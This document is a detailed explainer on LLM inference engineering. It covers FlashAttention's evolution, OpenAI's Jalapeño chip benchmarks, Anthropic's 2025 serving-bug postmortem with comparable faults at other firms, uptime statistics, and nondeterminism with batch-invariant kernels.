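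Softmax makes this harder, because every proportion depends on the whole row of scores. The kernel first subtracts the row's largest score from each score, since the exponentials could otherwise become too large for the number format. It then raises e to the power of each result and divides each exponential by the sum of them all. After one block, the kernel has neither the row's largest score nor the final sum.

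The kernel therefore keeps three running results for each query: the largest score so far (m), the sum of the exponentials (ℓ) and the sum of the values weighted by those exponentials (O). If a new block raises the largest score from m to m′, the kernel multiplies ℓ and O by e^(m − m′), which puts the old results on the new scale. It then adds the new block's contribution. After the last block, it divides O by ℓ.

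Suppose a query has scores of 1 and 3 in the first block and 4 and 2 in the second, and the four values are the single numbers 10, 20, 30 and 40. The table uses powers of 2 instead of e to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | m | ℓ | O |
|---|---|---|---|
| After block 1 | 3 | 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 | 0.25 × 10 + 1 × 20 = 22.5 |
| Rescaled by 2^(3 − 4) = 0.5 | 4 | 0.625 | 11.25 |
| After block 2 | 4 | 0.625 + 1 + 0.25 = 1.875 | 11.25 + 1 × 30 + 0.25 × 40 = 51.25 |

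The result is 51.25 / 1.875, or 27.33. Ordinary softmax over all four scores gives (2 × 10 + 8 × 20 + 16 × 30 + 4 × 40) / 30, which is also 27.33. FlashAttention computes the same result as ordinary attention, with no approximation.

Dao and colleagues measured the effect with GPT-2 on an A100, counting both the forward pass and the backward pass that training needs. Memory traffic fell from 40.3 to 4.4 gigabytes, and running time from 41.7 to 7.3 milliseconds. The new kernel did 13 percent more arithmetic, because it recomputed scores in the backward pass instead of storing them. Other researchers had tried to speed up attention by approximating it with less arithmetic, but Dao and colleagues point out that many of those methods ran no faster because they ignored the time spent moving data.

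### Four versions for three generations of GPU

The table shows the highest share of the GPU's rated 16-bit speed that each version reached in the forward pass, the only pass that inference uses.

| Version | GPU | Share of peak | What the rewrite responded to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (2022) | A100 | 30–50% | Main memory much slower than on-chip memory |
| 2 (2023) | A100 | 73% | Matrix units much faster than the other arithmetic circuits |
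| 3 (2024) | H100 | 75%, later 85% | Matrix units and a memory loader that work in the background |
| 4 (2026) | B200 | 71% | Matrix units twice as fast, exponential unit no faster |

Version 2 is faster on the same chip. Dao (2023) noted in *FlashAttention-2* that plain matrix multiplication reached 80 to 90 percent of the A100's peak speed, so version 1 was leaving much of the chip's capacity unused. The A100's matrix units do 16 times as many operations per second as its general-purpose circuits, so even a little other arithmetic takes a disproportionate amount of time. Version 1 divided by ℓ after every block, whereas version 2 divides once at the end, as in the example above. Version 2 also splits a long prompt among more of the GPU's processors. In language models, a token draws only on earlier ones, so skipping the tiles that contain only later tokens gives a further speed-up of 1.7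 to 1.8 times.

FlashAttention-2 used only 35 percent of the H100's peak throughput. The H100 can start a matrix multiplication or a memory transfer and do other work while it finishes, but FlashAttention-2 waited for each step to finish. Shah and colleagues rewrote the kernel so that one group of threads computes exponentials while another multiplies matrices, and then the two groups swap. This overlap saves time because the H100 is about 256 times slower at exponentials than at matrix multiplication. Even with only one exponential for every 512 multiplications, the exponentials take half as long as the multiplications. The first draft of *FlashAttention-3* reported that the new version reached 75 percent of the peak, and the conference version reports 85 percent.

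FlashAttention-3 doesn't run on the B200, because NVIDIA dropped the matrix instructions it relies on. *FlashAttention-4* (Zadouri, Hoehnerbach and colleagues, 2026) also reports that the B200's matrix units are twice as fast as the H100's, while its exponential unit is no faster. On an H100, a tile of 128 by 128 scores takes 2,048 clock cycles of matrix arithmetic and 1,024 of exponentials. On a B200, both take 1,024 cycles, so any delay in the exponentials holds up the whole kernel.

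Version 4 therefore computes 10 to 25 percent of the exponentials on other circuits, using a cubic polynomial. The polynomial is about 600 times less accurate than the exponential unit, but the kernel then rounds the result to 16 bits, which introduces an error about 40 times larger than the polynomial's. Version 4 also skips most of the rescaling, doing it only when a new largest score would change the scale by more than a factor of 256. In the example above, it would keep m at 3 and use weights of 2 and 0.5 for the second block. That gives 102.5 / 3.75, which is still 27.33.

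Some of this may not stay useful for long, because the B300 doubles the speed of the exponential unit. NVIDIA has also copied many of version 4's techniques into its own library, cuDNN, which now performs about as well. *Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) describes a kernel that beat version 4 by 7.3 percent on average on the B200. The gain came from training and from models that look at the whole text at once. In the case relevant to language-model prefill, the kernel was 1.5 percent slower than version 4.

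Even chips of the same generation can need different kernels. According to *MpFA* (2026), attention kernels written for the RTX 5090, a consumer Blackwell chip, can't make full use of data-center Blackwell chips, which have a separate on-chip memory for matrix results.

Engineers can write one kernel in a higher-level language and let a compiler adapt it to each chip, but the results vary. PyTorch's *Portable vLLM Model Inference Kernels in Helion* reports that, after separate tuning for each GPU, a matrix kernel ran 8 percent faster than NVIDIA's own on the H100 but 26 percent slower on the B200. It was slower on the B200 because the compiler didn't yet produce good matrix code for Blackwell, that GPU's architecture. Faster kernels may also do little for users. Many of the smaller kernels ran 1.2 to 1.7 times as fast as before, but vLLM's total throughput rose by only about 5 percent because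 these kernels account for a small part of each pass.

### OpenAI's first inference chip

A company that designs its own chip can also shape the hardware to suit the software. In June 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced Jalapeño, which it developed with the chip company Broadcom. On August 25 it published measurements in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The tests used InferenceX, the current name of SemiAnalysis's InferenceMAX benchmark, with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000. No system used speculative decoding. OpenAI ran the tests on its own chip and chose the systems to compare it with.

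| Model | Compared with | Peak tokens per second per kilowatt | Shortest gap between tokens | Shortest time for a whole request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | NVIDIA GB200 | 85,448 against 44,960 | 0.69 against 1.87 ms | 1.03 against 1.80 s |
| DeepSeek R1 | NVIDIA GB300 | 19,641 against 11,781 | 1.43 against 5.90 ms | 1.65 against 5.99 s |
| Kimi K2.5 | NVIDIA GB300 | 18,195 against 11,862 | 1.44 against 5.48 ms | 1.56 against 5.31 s |

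Jalapeño comes first in each figure. The throughput numbers seem to count input and output tokens together, so about eight in nine tokens come from prompts.

OpenAI divided throughput by each chip's rated power, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* objects that this favors Jalapeño and that OpenAI gave no GB300 result for GPT-OSS. Multiplying by the ratings to get throughput per chip puts Jalapeño 11 percent ahead of the GB200, but it puts the GB300 ahead of Jalapeño by 20 percent on R1 and 30 percent on Kimi. Still, dividing by power makes sense for a company that has more trouble getting electricity than chips. Jalapeño also stayed at or below 550 watts in the tests, so using its 700-watt rating may understate its efficiency.

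The post also claims 104 times the throughput on R1 "at previous TBT" (time between tokens). This compares the two systems at 169 tokens per second, the fastest speed the GB300 could give any user. The GB300 reaches that speed only when it serves almost nobody else, while Jalapeño can still run a large batch. The ratio is fair at that extreme, but it is of little use for judging a service with normal traffic.

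In *OpenAI Jalapeño*, Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis confirm that they saw the benchmark run in OpenAI's lab and that the chip's answers to school math problems were as accurate as those from NVIDIA's chips. But OpenAI supplied all the numbers, and SemiAnalysis didn't run its full set of tests. They also call the comparison with Blackwell, the generation that includes the GB200 and GB300, somewhat unfair because Jalapeño uses a newer type of memory, HBM4. NVIDIA's Rubin also uses HBM4 and was already reaching customers. Jalapeño produced more output per megawatt than Rubin did in its published July results, even though Rubin was using multi-token prediction, and about the same output per dollar.

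OpenAI has a commercial reason to publish strong results. Its finance chief, Friar (2026), writes in *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* that having a choice of hardware helps the company keep suppliers' prices down. OpenAI still needs those suppliers because Jalapeño isn't designed for training (Axios, *OpenAI says its Jalapeño chip offers spicy performance*, 2026). OpenAI planned to start deploying the chip by the end of 2026, but Shan and colleagues expect most of the production in late 2027, so the published figures describe early samples.

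### How inference chips differ in memory design

On a GPU, any processor can read any part of main memory, but the data takes a long route. Kernels hide the delay by working on a lot of data at once, which is easier with large batches than with small ones. Jalapeño divides its processors and main memory into slices and gives each group of processors a short path to its own slice. Engineers then have to place the weights and KV caches near the processors that use them. The chip's memory bandwidth is 15.4 terabytes per second, so it could read the 70-gigabyte model from the first section in 4.5 milliseconds, compared with 21 milliseconds for an H100.

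The table compares the main designs. The last column is a rough guide, since all of these chips can run both phases.

| Chip | Where it keeps weights and caches | What it suits |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA GPUs | HBM, shared by all processors | Both phases, best with large batches |
| Google TPUs, AWS Trainium | HBM, with on-chip memory that software manages | Prefill and large decode batches |
| Jalapeño | HBM, in slices next to the processors | Both phases, including small decode batches |
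| Groq | On-chip memory | Fast decode |
| Cerebras | On-chip memory on a chip the size of a wafer | Fast decode |

Shan and colleagues say the very large matrix units in TPUs and Trainium can sit partly idle unless batches are big or the model's dimensions divide evenly. Which chip looks best therefore depends partly on the model's design. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that DeepSeek designed its experts for NVIDIA's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, and that they run poorly on TPUs for that reason.

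Groq and Cerebras chips avoid slow reads from main memory, which is a large advantage in decode and a smaller one in compute-bound prefill, but their capacity is limited. Groq's first chip held 230 megabytes, so a 70-gigabyte model would need more than 300 of them, not counting memory for users' KV caches. Cerebras's third-generation chip holds 44 gigabytes, so the same model would need two.

OpenAI runs prefill and decode on the same Jalapeño chips. This surprised Shan and colleagues, because separating the two phases helps a good deal on NVIDIA and AMD GPUs. They attribute the choice to the mix of input and output, which changes during the day and has shifted over the years from short chats to long agent sessions, so no fixed split of the chips would suit the traffic for long.

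### How much depends on software

OpenAI writes that each new model family still needs its own kernels on Jalapeño, and some of them run to about 3,000 lines. OpenAI had no kernel for DeepSeek's compressed attention until it prepared R1 for the benchmark. It relied heavily on its coding agents for this work, and throughput at some speeds more than doubled in under two weeks on the same chip. A kernel rewritten for one chip can also introduce errors that don't appear on other chips, as Anthropic learned in 2025.

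The best-known figure for gains from software is the 14-fold increase in DeepSeek-R1's throughput that Lee and colleagues cite. It comes from *AI Value Capture*, a SemiAnalysis article (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026). The article plots InferenceX results for R1 on NVIDIA's B300, again with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. A basic setup produced about 1,000 tokens per second per GPU. Spreading the experts over many GPUs and separating prefill from decode raised this to about 8,000, and adding multi-token prediction raised it to about 14,000.

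Most of the gain therefore came from the layout that DeepSeek had described in early 2025. The 14-fold gain is very large, but it compares a basic setup with a well-tuned one, so an operator that already uses these methods can't expect it again. Nishball and colleagues put the best GB300 setup at about 17 times the throughput of the best H100 setup with 8-bit numbers, at a cost per GPU about 70 percent higher. A company that ran the newest hardware with a basic configuration could lose most of the performance it had paid for.

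### What InferenceX and MLPerf measure

InferenceX gives whole curves of throughput against speed, but its fixed-length tests use unrelated prompts and so miss the savings from prefix caching. SemiAnalysis has therefore added AgentX, which replays long, multi-turn coding-agent sessions. The caches from such sessions often outgrow GPU memory. SemiAnalysis' *vLLM* reports that moving them to the computer's main memory instead of recomputing them raised output by 81.7 percent for DeepSeek-V4, a gain that a test with unrelated prompts couldn't have detected. A kernel change that gained 2.3 percent on fixed-length requests, on the other hand, may make no visible difference in real sessions. OpenAI published no AgentX results for Jalapeño, so its performance with coding agents, one of the uses OpenAI designed it for, remains untested in public.

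MLPerf Inference fixes the model, data, required accuracy and latency limits, and companies submit the highest throughput they can reach within them. The shared rules make results easier to compare than companies' own tests. But each result covers only one point on the tradeoff between speed and throughput, so it doesn't show whether a system does best at some other speed. MLPerf also doesn't report cost, and companies can choose not to submit a chip that would do badly.

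Both benchmarks run open models on systems that engineers have tuned for the test, so an operator with an ordinary configuration may get much lower performance from the same hardware.

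## Anthropic's 2025 serving bugs: when answers get worse without an outage

In August 2025, some users of Claude, Anthropic's family of models, began to complain that its answers had become worse. The service stayed up, and most users noticed nothing. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), published on September 17, traces the complaints to three bugs in the serving system. The bugs overlapped for about a week, which made each one harder to find.

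Anthropic runs Claude on NVIDIA GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own API (the interface that other companies' software calls), Amazon Bedrock or Google Cloud's Vertex AI. Anthropic aims for the same quality everywhere, but each chip needs its own optimizations. Engineers therefore have to check every change on all the chips and configurations, and a bug on one of them may affect only some of a model's users.

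### Short requests on long-context servers

Anthropic had configured separate servers for an upcoming version of Sonnet 4 that could accept a million tokens. From August 5, its routing software mistakenly sent some short requests to those servers, and the answers were worse. Anthropic doesn't explain why those servers handled short requests badly.

At first the bug affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change unexpectedly sent many more short requests to the wrong servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, the bug affected 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests.

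Routing was also "sticky", so a user's follow-up messages were likely to go to the same server that had handled an earlier request. Sticky routing helps reuse the KV cache, but here it meant that some people repeatedly got poor answers while others never saw a problem.

About 30 percent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. A low error rate can affect that many users because a coding agent sends many requests. If each request had an independent 0.8 percent chance of going to the wrong server, someone who sent 45 would have a 30 percent chance of at least one error. The real calculation is more complicated because of sticky routing and the jump in misrouting at the end of August.

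### Thai characters in English answers

On August 25, Anthropic deployed a faulty configuration to the TPU servers behind its own API. An optimization meant to speed up generation then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that almost never fit the context. Some people who asked a question in English saw Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Engineers reversed the change on September 2 and added a test for unexpected characters to the release process.

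### How the likeliest token disappeared

The remaining bug was in how the engine selects candidate tokens before drawing one. Claude uses top-p sampling, which keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a threshold, usually 99 or 99.9 percent, and discards the rest to avoid nonsense. This requires the tokens in order of probability, but a full sort is slow because Claude is spread over dozens of chips. Anthropic therefore used an approximate version of top-k selection, which finds only the k most likely tokens. The approximation was slightly less accurate than an exact search but much faster.

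Suppose the text so far is "The sky is", there are only five candidate tokens, and k is 3. The last three columns of the table show each token's chance after the engine discards some candidates and scales up the rest to total 100 percent.

| Token | Model's probability | Exact top 3 | Approximate top 3, minor error | Approximate top 3, serious error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 55% | 60% | 64% | – |
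| clear | 25% | 27% | 29% | 58% |
| gray | 12% | 13% | – | 28% |
| falling | 6% | – | 7% | 14% |
| Tuesday | 2% | – | – | – |

An approximate method may miss a token near the cutoff, as with "gray" in the fourth column. With a realistic k, tokens near the cutoff are so improbable that this hardly matters. But on Anthropic's TPUs, the operation sometimes returned completely wrong results for certain batch sizes and model configurations. It could drop "blue", the most likely token.

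An earlier workaround had been hiding this fault. In December 2024, Anthropic discovered that its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at temperature zero, where the engine should always choose it. Engineers added the workaround and later traced the problem to a mix of number formats. The model computed probabilities in a 16-bit format called bf16, but the TPU's vector processors work in 32 bits. To save time, the compiler (XLA, which translates the code into TPU instructions) could run some steps in 32 bits, so steps that should have agreed on the most likely token sometimes didn't.

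In a simplified example, the most likely token has a probability of 0.4012, which bf16 rounds to about 0.4004. One step finds the maximum in 32 bits and gets 0.4012. The next step keeps only tokens that reach this maximum, but it compares the rounded values. Since 0.4004 is less than 0.4012, it discards the most likely token.

On August 25 or 26, 2025 (the postmortem gives both dates), Anthropic released new sampling code that corrected the precision problem. Engineers also removed the workaround, believing they had fixed the underlying cause. Removing it exposed the fault in approximate top-k. The fault was very hard to pin down because the result could depend on which operation ran just before or whether a debugging tool was on, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic's code for demonstrating the fault gave the right answer on an ordinary processor.

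During the investigation, the engineers found that exact top-k slowed the service much less than it once had. Anthropic switched to it, moved more of the sampling arithmetic to 32 bits, and accepted a small loss of efficiency.

### Who received the bad answers

| Bug | Models | Dates on Anthropic's own API | Share of requests | Other clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong servers | Sonnet 4 | From August 5, fix deployed September 4 | 0.8%, rising to 16% in the worst hour | Bedrock: 0.18% at its peak; Vertex AI: under 0.0004% |
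| Corrupted output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 | August 25–28 | Not published | Not affected |
| Corrupted output | Sonnet 4 | August 25 to September 2 | Not published | Not affected |
| Top-k selection | Haiku 3.5 | Late August to September 4 | Not published | Not affected |
| Top-k selection | Opus 3, probably | Late August to September 12 | Not published | Not affected |

Anthropic also reversed the top-k change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, though its engineers could not reproduce the bug there. The routing fix reached all of Anthropic's own service and Vertex AI by September 16, and Bedrock by September 18.

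The public learned about this in stages. On September 9, Anthropic's status page entry *Model output quality* (2025) described two bugs and reported that the routing error had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. Three days later, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the list of affected models. It did not publish the 16 percent figure until the postmortem.

### Why it took weeks to find the bugs

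Before a release, Anthropic runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance tests. Engineers also check some answers by hand and try the change on a small group of users. Anthropic says these checks missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so it can still finish a test task correctly.

Random variation in test scores also makes these bugs hard to detect. A model that usually gets 80 percent on a 500-question test will vary by about 1.8 points from one sample of questions to another. Suppose 16 percent of requests go to a bad server, where a tenth of the answers that should have been right come out wrong. The score falls by about 1.3 points, which is less than the normal variation. If only 0.8 percent of requests are affected, it falls by less than a tenth of a point. Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

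Tests can also be too slow, as Todd Underwood, Anthropic's head of reliability, discussed in Runtime's *As AI adoption surges, AI uptime remains a big problem*. Developers designed many evaluations to track progress during training, where one result a day is enough. A test that takes 16 hours is expensive and a poor way to monitor a live service.

User reports were confusing because each bug caused different symptoms and appeared at different rates on different platforms. Taken together, the reports seemed to describe random deterioration. When complaints jumped on August 29, Anthropic didn't immediately connect them with that day's load-balancing change. Its privacy rules also restrict when engineers may read users' conversations, especially ones that users haven't submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't see the bad answers they were trying to reproduce.

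Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish a working system from a broken one. It also promised to run quality tests continuously on the live service, since a test on a separate, correctly configured server can't detect a routing error. It promised tools to help engineers investigate user feedback without weakening the privacy rules. It still asks users to report bad answers, which suggests that its own monitoring isn't sufficient.

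### Similar faults at other companies

Anthropic disclosed more than most companies do, but OpenAI has had comparable problems. In February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce gibberish, which made the problem easy to notice. OpenAI (2024) explained that kernels had given incorrect results on certain GPU configurations, so the model picked slightly wrong numbers when choosing tokens.

In autumn 2025, users complained that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, was getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the Codex team investigated and found no single large fault. The team found that some older hardware performed slightly worse on evaluations, and removed it. They also found a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts the model to tokens that fit a required format. The bug pushed the model into unfamiliar token sequences, and it sometimes switched language mid-sentence.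 OpenAI estimated that this affected fewer than 0.25 percent of sessions.

To investigate, OpenAI moved all its employees to the same setup as its customers, removed more than 60 software switches that could have affected the results, and reviewed over 100 code changes to the API that Codex uses. It also improved its feedback tool so engineers could trace a bad conversation to the exact hardware that had served it. Part of the decline came from Codex itself, which summarizes long conversations to save space and becomes less accurate each time it does so.

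Zhipu, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had a fault that appeared only under heavy load. According to a news summary, *Zhipu AI Reveals "Scaling Pain"*, users of GLM-5 coding agents reported garbled and repetitive output that engineers couldn't reproduce in a standard setup. After weeks of work, the engineers imitated live traffic and reproduced the fault in 3 to 5 of every 10,000 requests.

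Zhipu runs prefill and decode on separate machines, as DeepSeek does. When a request ended early, the decode machine could give that request's cache memory to another request while the prefill machine was still writing to it. The late data then corrupted the other request's cache. Zhipu now makes the decode machine wait for confirmation that no writes are in progress before reusing the memory, which cut the error rate by about 70 percent or more. Zhipu also fixed a second bug, in which the GPU could start reading a cache before the cache had finished loading.

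Zhipu found that speculative decoding can show when an answer is going wrong. If the target model rejects almost every draft token, the cache may be corrupt, and if it accepts nearly all of them, the model may be repeating itself. The engine now stops an answer when either measure passes a limit. This check runs during every answer, without a separate evaluation or anyone reading the conversation, though it probably wouldn't catch a fluent answer that is wrong.

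Errors can also arise outside the serving engine. Red Hat (2026), which develops software for serving models, warns that the layer between an application and a model may drop part of a conversation or pass on tool descriptions in the wrong format. These errors make the model less accurate without causing any test to fail. Red Hat recommends running a benchmark through the complete system and comparing the score with one obtained by calling the provider directly. A customer can do this without access to the provider's servers.

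### Load balancing and product changes in 2026

On January 12 and 13, 2026, Anthropic had another load-balancing problem, which was much easier to notice. According to Anthropic's *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), mismatched server configurations overloaded some servers by sending them too much traffic. Users got errors for about two hours in total across two incidents. On January 13, Anthropic announced a fix 12 minutes after opening the entry on its status page. In 2025, it had taken 30 days to deploy a fix for the routing bug, because requests sent to the wrong servers still returned answers.

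Complaints about Claude Code that spring sounded much like those of 2025, but Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* attributes them to three changes in the product rather than the serving system. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays, and later added an instruction to keep answers short. It had also introduced a feature meant to delete old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour. Because of a bug, the feature kept deleting reasoning at every later turn, so Claude lost the reasoning behind its earlier choices. The deletions also stopped requests from matching the prompt cache, which Anthropic believes used up customers' allowances faster.

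Again, Anthropic's evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first. A broader set of evaluations later showed that the instruction to be brief had lowered one score by 3 percent. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), the company acknowledged an industry-wide shortage of computing capacity but maintained that these problems had specific technical causes. Still, Anthropic had lowered the default reasoning effort on purpose, after tests showed that doing so reduced intelligence slightly and shortened delays considerably. The company says it never intentionally degrades its models, but that assurance doesn't cover the settings of products that use them.

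### What uptime measures

Companies describe availability in "nines". A service with 99 percent uptime (two nines) may be down for 3.65 days a year, one with 99.9 percent for 8.8 hours, and one with 99.99 percent for 53 minutes. A single incident can last longer than 53 minutes. On February 19, 2025, a misconfigured experiment overloaded OpenAI's servers, and many ChatGPT users got blank responses for 91 minutes, according to OpenAI's *Elevated errors for ChatGPT* (2025).

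In *Inference Engineering*, Kiely writes that the APIs for GPT and Claude are "stuck at two nines", while a dedicated deployment of an open model can reach four or more. The table shows the companies' own figures for checking the first claim. These come from OpenAI's status pages (2026) for December to March, Anthropic's status pages for June and August, and Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* for September. Each figure covers roughly 90 days.

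| Service | End of period | Uptime | Downtime over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI APIs | March 2026 | 99.99% | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI APIs | September 4, 2026 | 99.94% | 1.3 hours |
| ChatGPT | March 2026 | 99.91% | 1.9 hours |
| ChatGPT | September 4, 2026 | 99.64% | 7.8 hours |
| Claude API | June 10, 2026 | 99.17% | 17.9 hours |
| Claude API | August 26, 2026 | 99.46% | 11.7 hours |
| Claude website and app | June 10, 2026 | 98.82% | 25.5 hours |
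| Claude website and app | August 26, 2026 | 99.36% | 13.8 hours |

Kiely is right about the Claude API but wrong about OpenAI's, which had three nines in the later period and four in the earlier one. The claim was closer to the truth in 2025. That October, Runtime reported that both companies had struggled to stay above 99 percent uptime, while the three biggest cloud companies had averaged 99.97 percent in 2024.

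OpenAI notes that its numbers are averages over all models, customers and types of error, so a particular customer may have had a worse experience. The companies also maintain these pages themselves. Notebookcheck found that when several providers had failures on September 3, 2026, users reported problems before the official entries appeared.

Kiely's claim about dedicated deployments, which Baseten sells, is harder to test because it is about what they can achieve. According to Together AI's *What does 99.9% uptime mean for inference?* (2026), a service has to survive the failure of a server to reach 99 percent uptime, the loss of a data center to reach 99.9 percent, and an outage across a whole region to reach 99.99 percent. Together AI also sells inference, but the tiers give a sensible idea of the cost, since a customer who wants 99.99 percent has to pay for spare capacity in more than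 one region. Closed models can also have high availability. Claude for Government, which Anthropic lists separately, had 100.0 percent uptime in the 90 days to August 26, although it may well have much less traffic.

Uptime figures based on errors would miss most of what went wrong in August 2025, because a request that returns a bad answer still counts as a success. From August 5 to 29, the routing bug affected 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. With steady traffic, that equals about 4.6 hours of requests. During an outage of that length, users would have known to wait or switch to another model, but users affected by the bug had no reason to distrust the answers they got.

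Incident records probably undercount such failures too, because a fault is recorded only after somebody notices it. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) studied 156 serious incidents at Microsoft. About 60 percent were failures of the inference engine, and about 40 percent of those were timeouts, which software can easily detect. Automatic monitoring caught about 74 percent of all the incidents.

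### Would more engineers have prevented this?

Anthropic's bugs aren't good evidence that it had too few inference engineers. According to Kiely, leading AI labs such as Anthropic already employed many of the world's few specialists when ChatGPT came out in 2022. Some critics blamed Anthropic's methods. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes the programmer Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. Anthropic's published test for the compiler fault printed its results but didn't check them. Hearn's criticism is reasonable, but a simple unit test could easily have missed this fault, which appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran around it.

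The number of platforms also mattered. Philipp Schmid of Google DeepMind, also quoted by InfoQ, wondered whether the flexibility of using three kinds of chip was worth the slower development and the effect on customers. Anthropic has kept all three and argues that the variety lets it match each task to a suitable chip and makes the service more resilient. A company that uses one kind of chip has less to test but fewer alternatives when that chip is scarce.

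Much reliability work doesn't need rare expertise. In the Microsoft study, Ranganathan and colleagues found that only about 28 percent of incidents required an urgent software fix. Operators resolved many of the others by redirecting traffic or adding capacity. Underwood told Runtime that much of the remaining work at Anthropic was regular engineering in an unusually complex setting. Venkat Venkataramani, who runs application infrastructure at OpenAI, considered the speed of growth the biggest challenge.

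Silent faults require more staff and expertise to diagnose. OpenAI assigned some of its best engineers full time to the Codex complaints, and according to Tibo, the company then set up a permanent team and began hiring for it. To diagnose the top-k bug, Anthropic's engineers had to understand sampling, number formats and the TPU compiler well enough to isolate the fault in a few lines of code. They then sent those lines directly to the XLA engineer who had developed the algorithm, a contact few smaller companies are likely to have.

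## Same model, different answers: nondeterminism and differences between providers

Bugs made Anthropic's answers worse, but a serving system that works correctly can also give different answers to the same prompt, even with identical weights and at temperature zero. These differences come from rounding and are usually harmless. Larger differences appear when several companies serve the same open model, because each chooses its own software, precision and settings.

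### Why the order of addition matters

Computers store most of a model's numbers in floating-point form, which keeps a fixed number of significant digits. With three digits, 1,230 + 23.4 comes to 1,250, because the last 3.4 doesn't fit. The order of the additions affects which digits are lost. In ordinary 64-bit arithmetic, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to the much larger number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1.

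A language model computes each token's score by adding up thousands of products, which introduces small rounding errors. These errors matter when two tokens have almost the same score, because a change in the last digit can change which one the model picks. The model then builds the rest of the answer on a different word.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) measured how often this happens. The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero and let each answer run for 1,000 tokens. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens. At the 103rd token, 992 answers gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". Both are correct, and the answers split further after that.

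### How other users' requests change an answer

The kernels that a language model uses in inference add numbers in the same order every time if they get the same batch. When Thinking Machines Lab ran the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU, the results were identical to the last bit. This is evidence against an explanation that engineers often gave for nondeterminism, which is that the GPU's many parallel processors add their results in whatever order they finish, and that order is unpredictable.

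In a live service, the batch size keeps changing. When the batch is large, each processor can compute whole sums. When it is small, there are too few sums to keep all the processors busy, so the kernel splits each sum across several processors and adds up the partial results.

Suppose a computer that keeps three significant digits has to add 100, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. One processor working from left to right gets 100 at every step, because 100.4 rounds to 100. If two processors share the work, one adds 100 and 0.4 and gets 100, while the other adds 0.4 and 0.4 and gets 0.8. Adding those two results gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

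Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service at that moment, which a user can't see or control. The same thing happens on TPUs and ordinary processors.

Prefix caching can have a similar effect. Suppose an attention kernel processes keys in blocks of 32 and handles cached keys separately from new ones. If a 128-token prompt is entirely new, the kernel adds up four blocks. If 80 tokens are already cached, those take three blocks and the other 48 take two, so it adds up five. A repeated prompt may therefore get a slightly different answer just because the engine reused part of the earlier work.

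### Batch-invariant kernels and what they cost

A batch-invariant kernel adds up the numbers for each request in the same order, whatever else is in the batch. For matrix multiplication, Thinking Machines Lab used one kernel configuration for every batch size, which made it about 20 percent slower than NVIDIA's library. For attention, it split the cached tokens into parts of a fixed size instead of a fixed number of parts. 1,000 cached tokens always split into three parts of 256 and one of 232, even if four parts of 250 or two of 500 would use the GPU better at that moment. With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical.

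Determinism slowed the whole system more than it slowed the matrix kernels alone. Ordinary vLLM took 26 seconds to complete 1,000 short requests to Qwen3-8B on one GPU, while the deterministic version took 55 seconds at first and 42 with a better attention kernel. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), which built on this work, reported a slowdown of about 34 percent.

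Both engines still offer a deterministic mode in late 2026, but operators have to turn it on. vLLM's *Batch Invariance* describes the feature as a beta and lists the models its developers have tested, including DeepSeek-V3 and gpt-oss. The feature works on recent NVIDIA GPUs and on some AMD and Intel chips. According to *Deterministic Inference*, SGLang's mode also covers temperatures above zero. It fixes the seed, the number from which the software generates its random draws, so the same seed always gives the same answer, and changing the seed varies it.

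The slowdown can be much greater on larger models. *Detent* (Xin, Feng et al., 2026) tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-30B-A3B on four H100s. SGLang's deterministic mode took 1.6 to 6.3 times as long per output token as the normal settings, and vLLM's took 2.8 to 10.3 times as long. The worst figures are from tests in which requests arrived faster than the deterministic mode could finish them.

One customer's request for repeatable answers can also slow down everyone else's requests. *LLM-42* (2026) reports that adding a single deterministic request cut a batch's throughput by 56 percent, because the engine had to run the whole batch through the slower kernels. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly use deterministic modes for debugging and verification.

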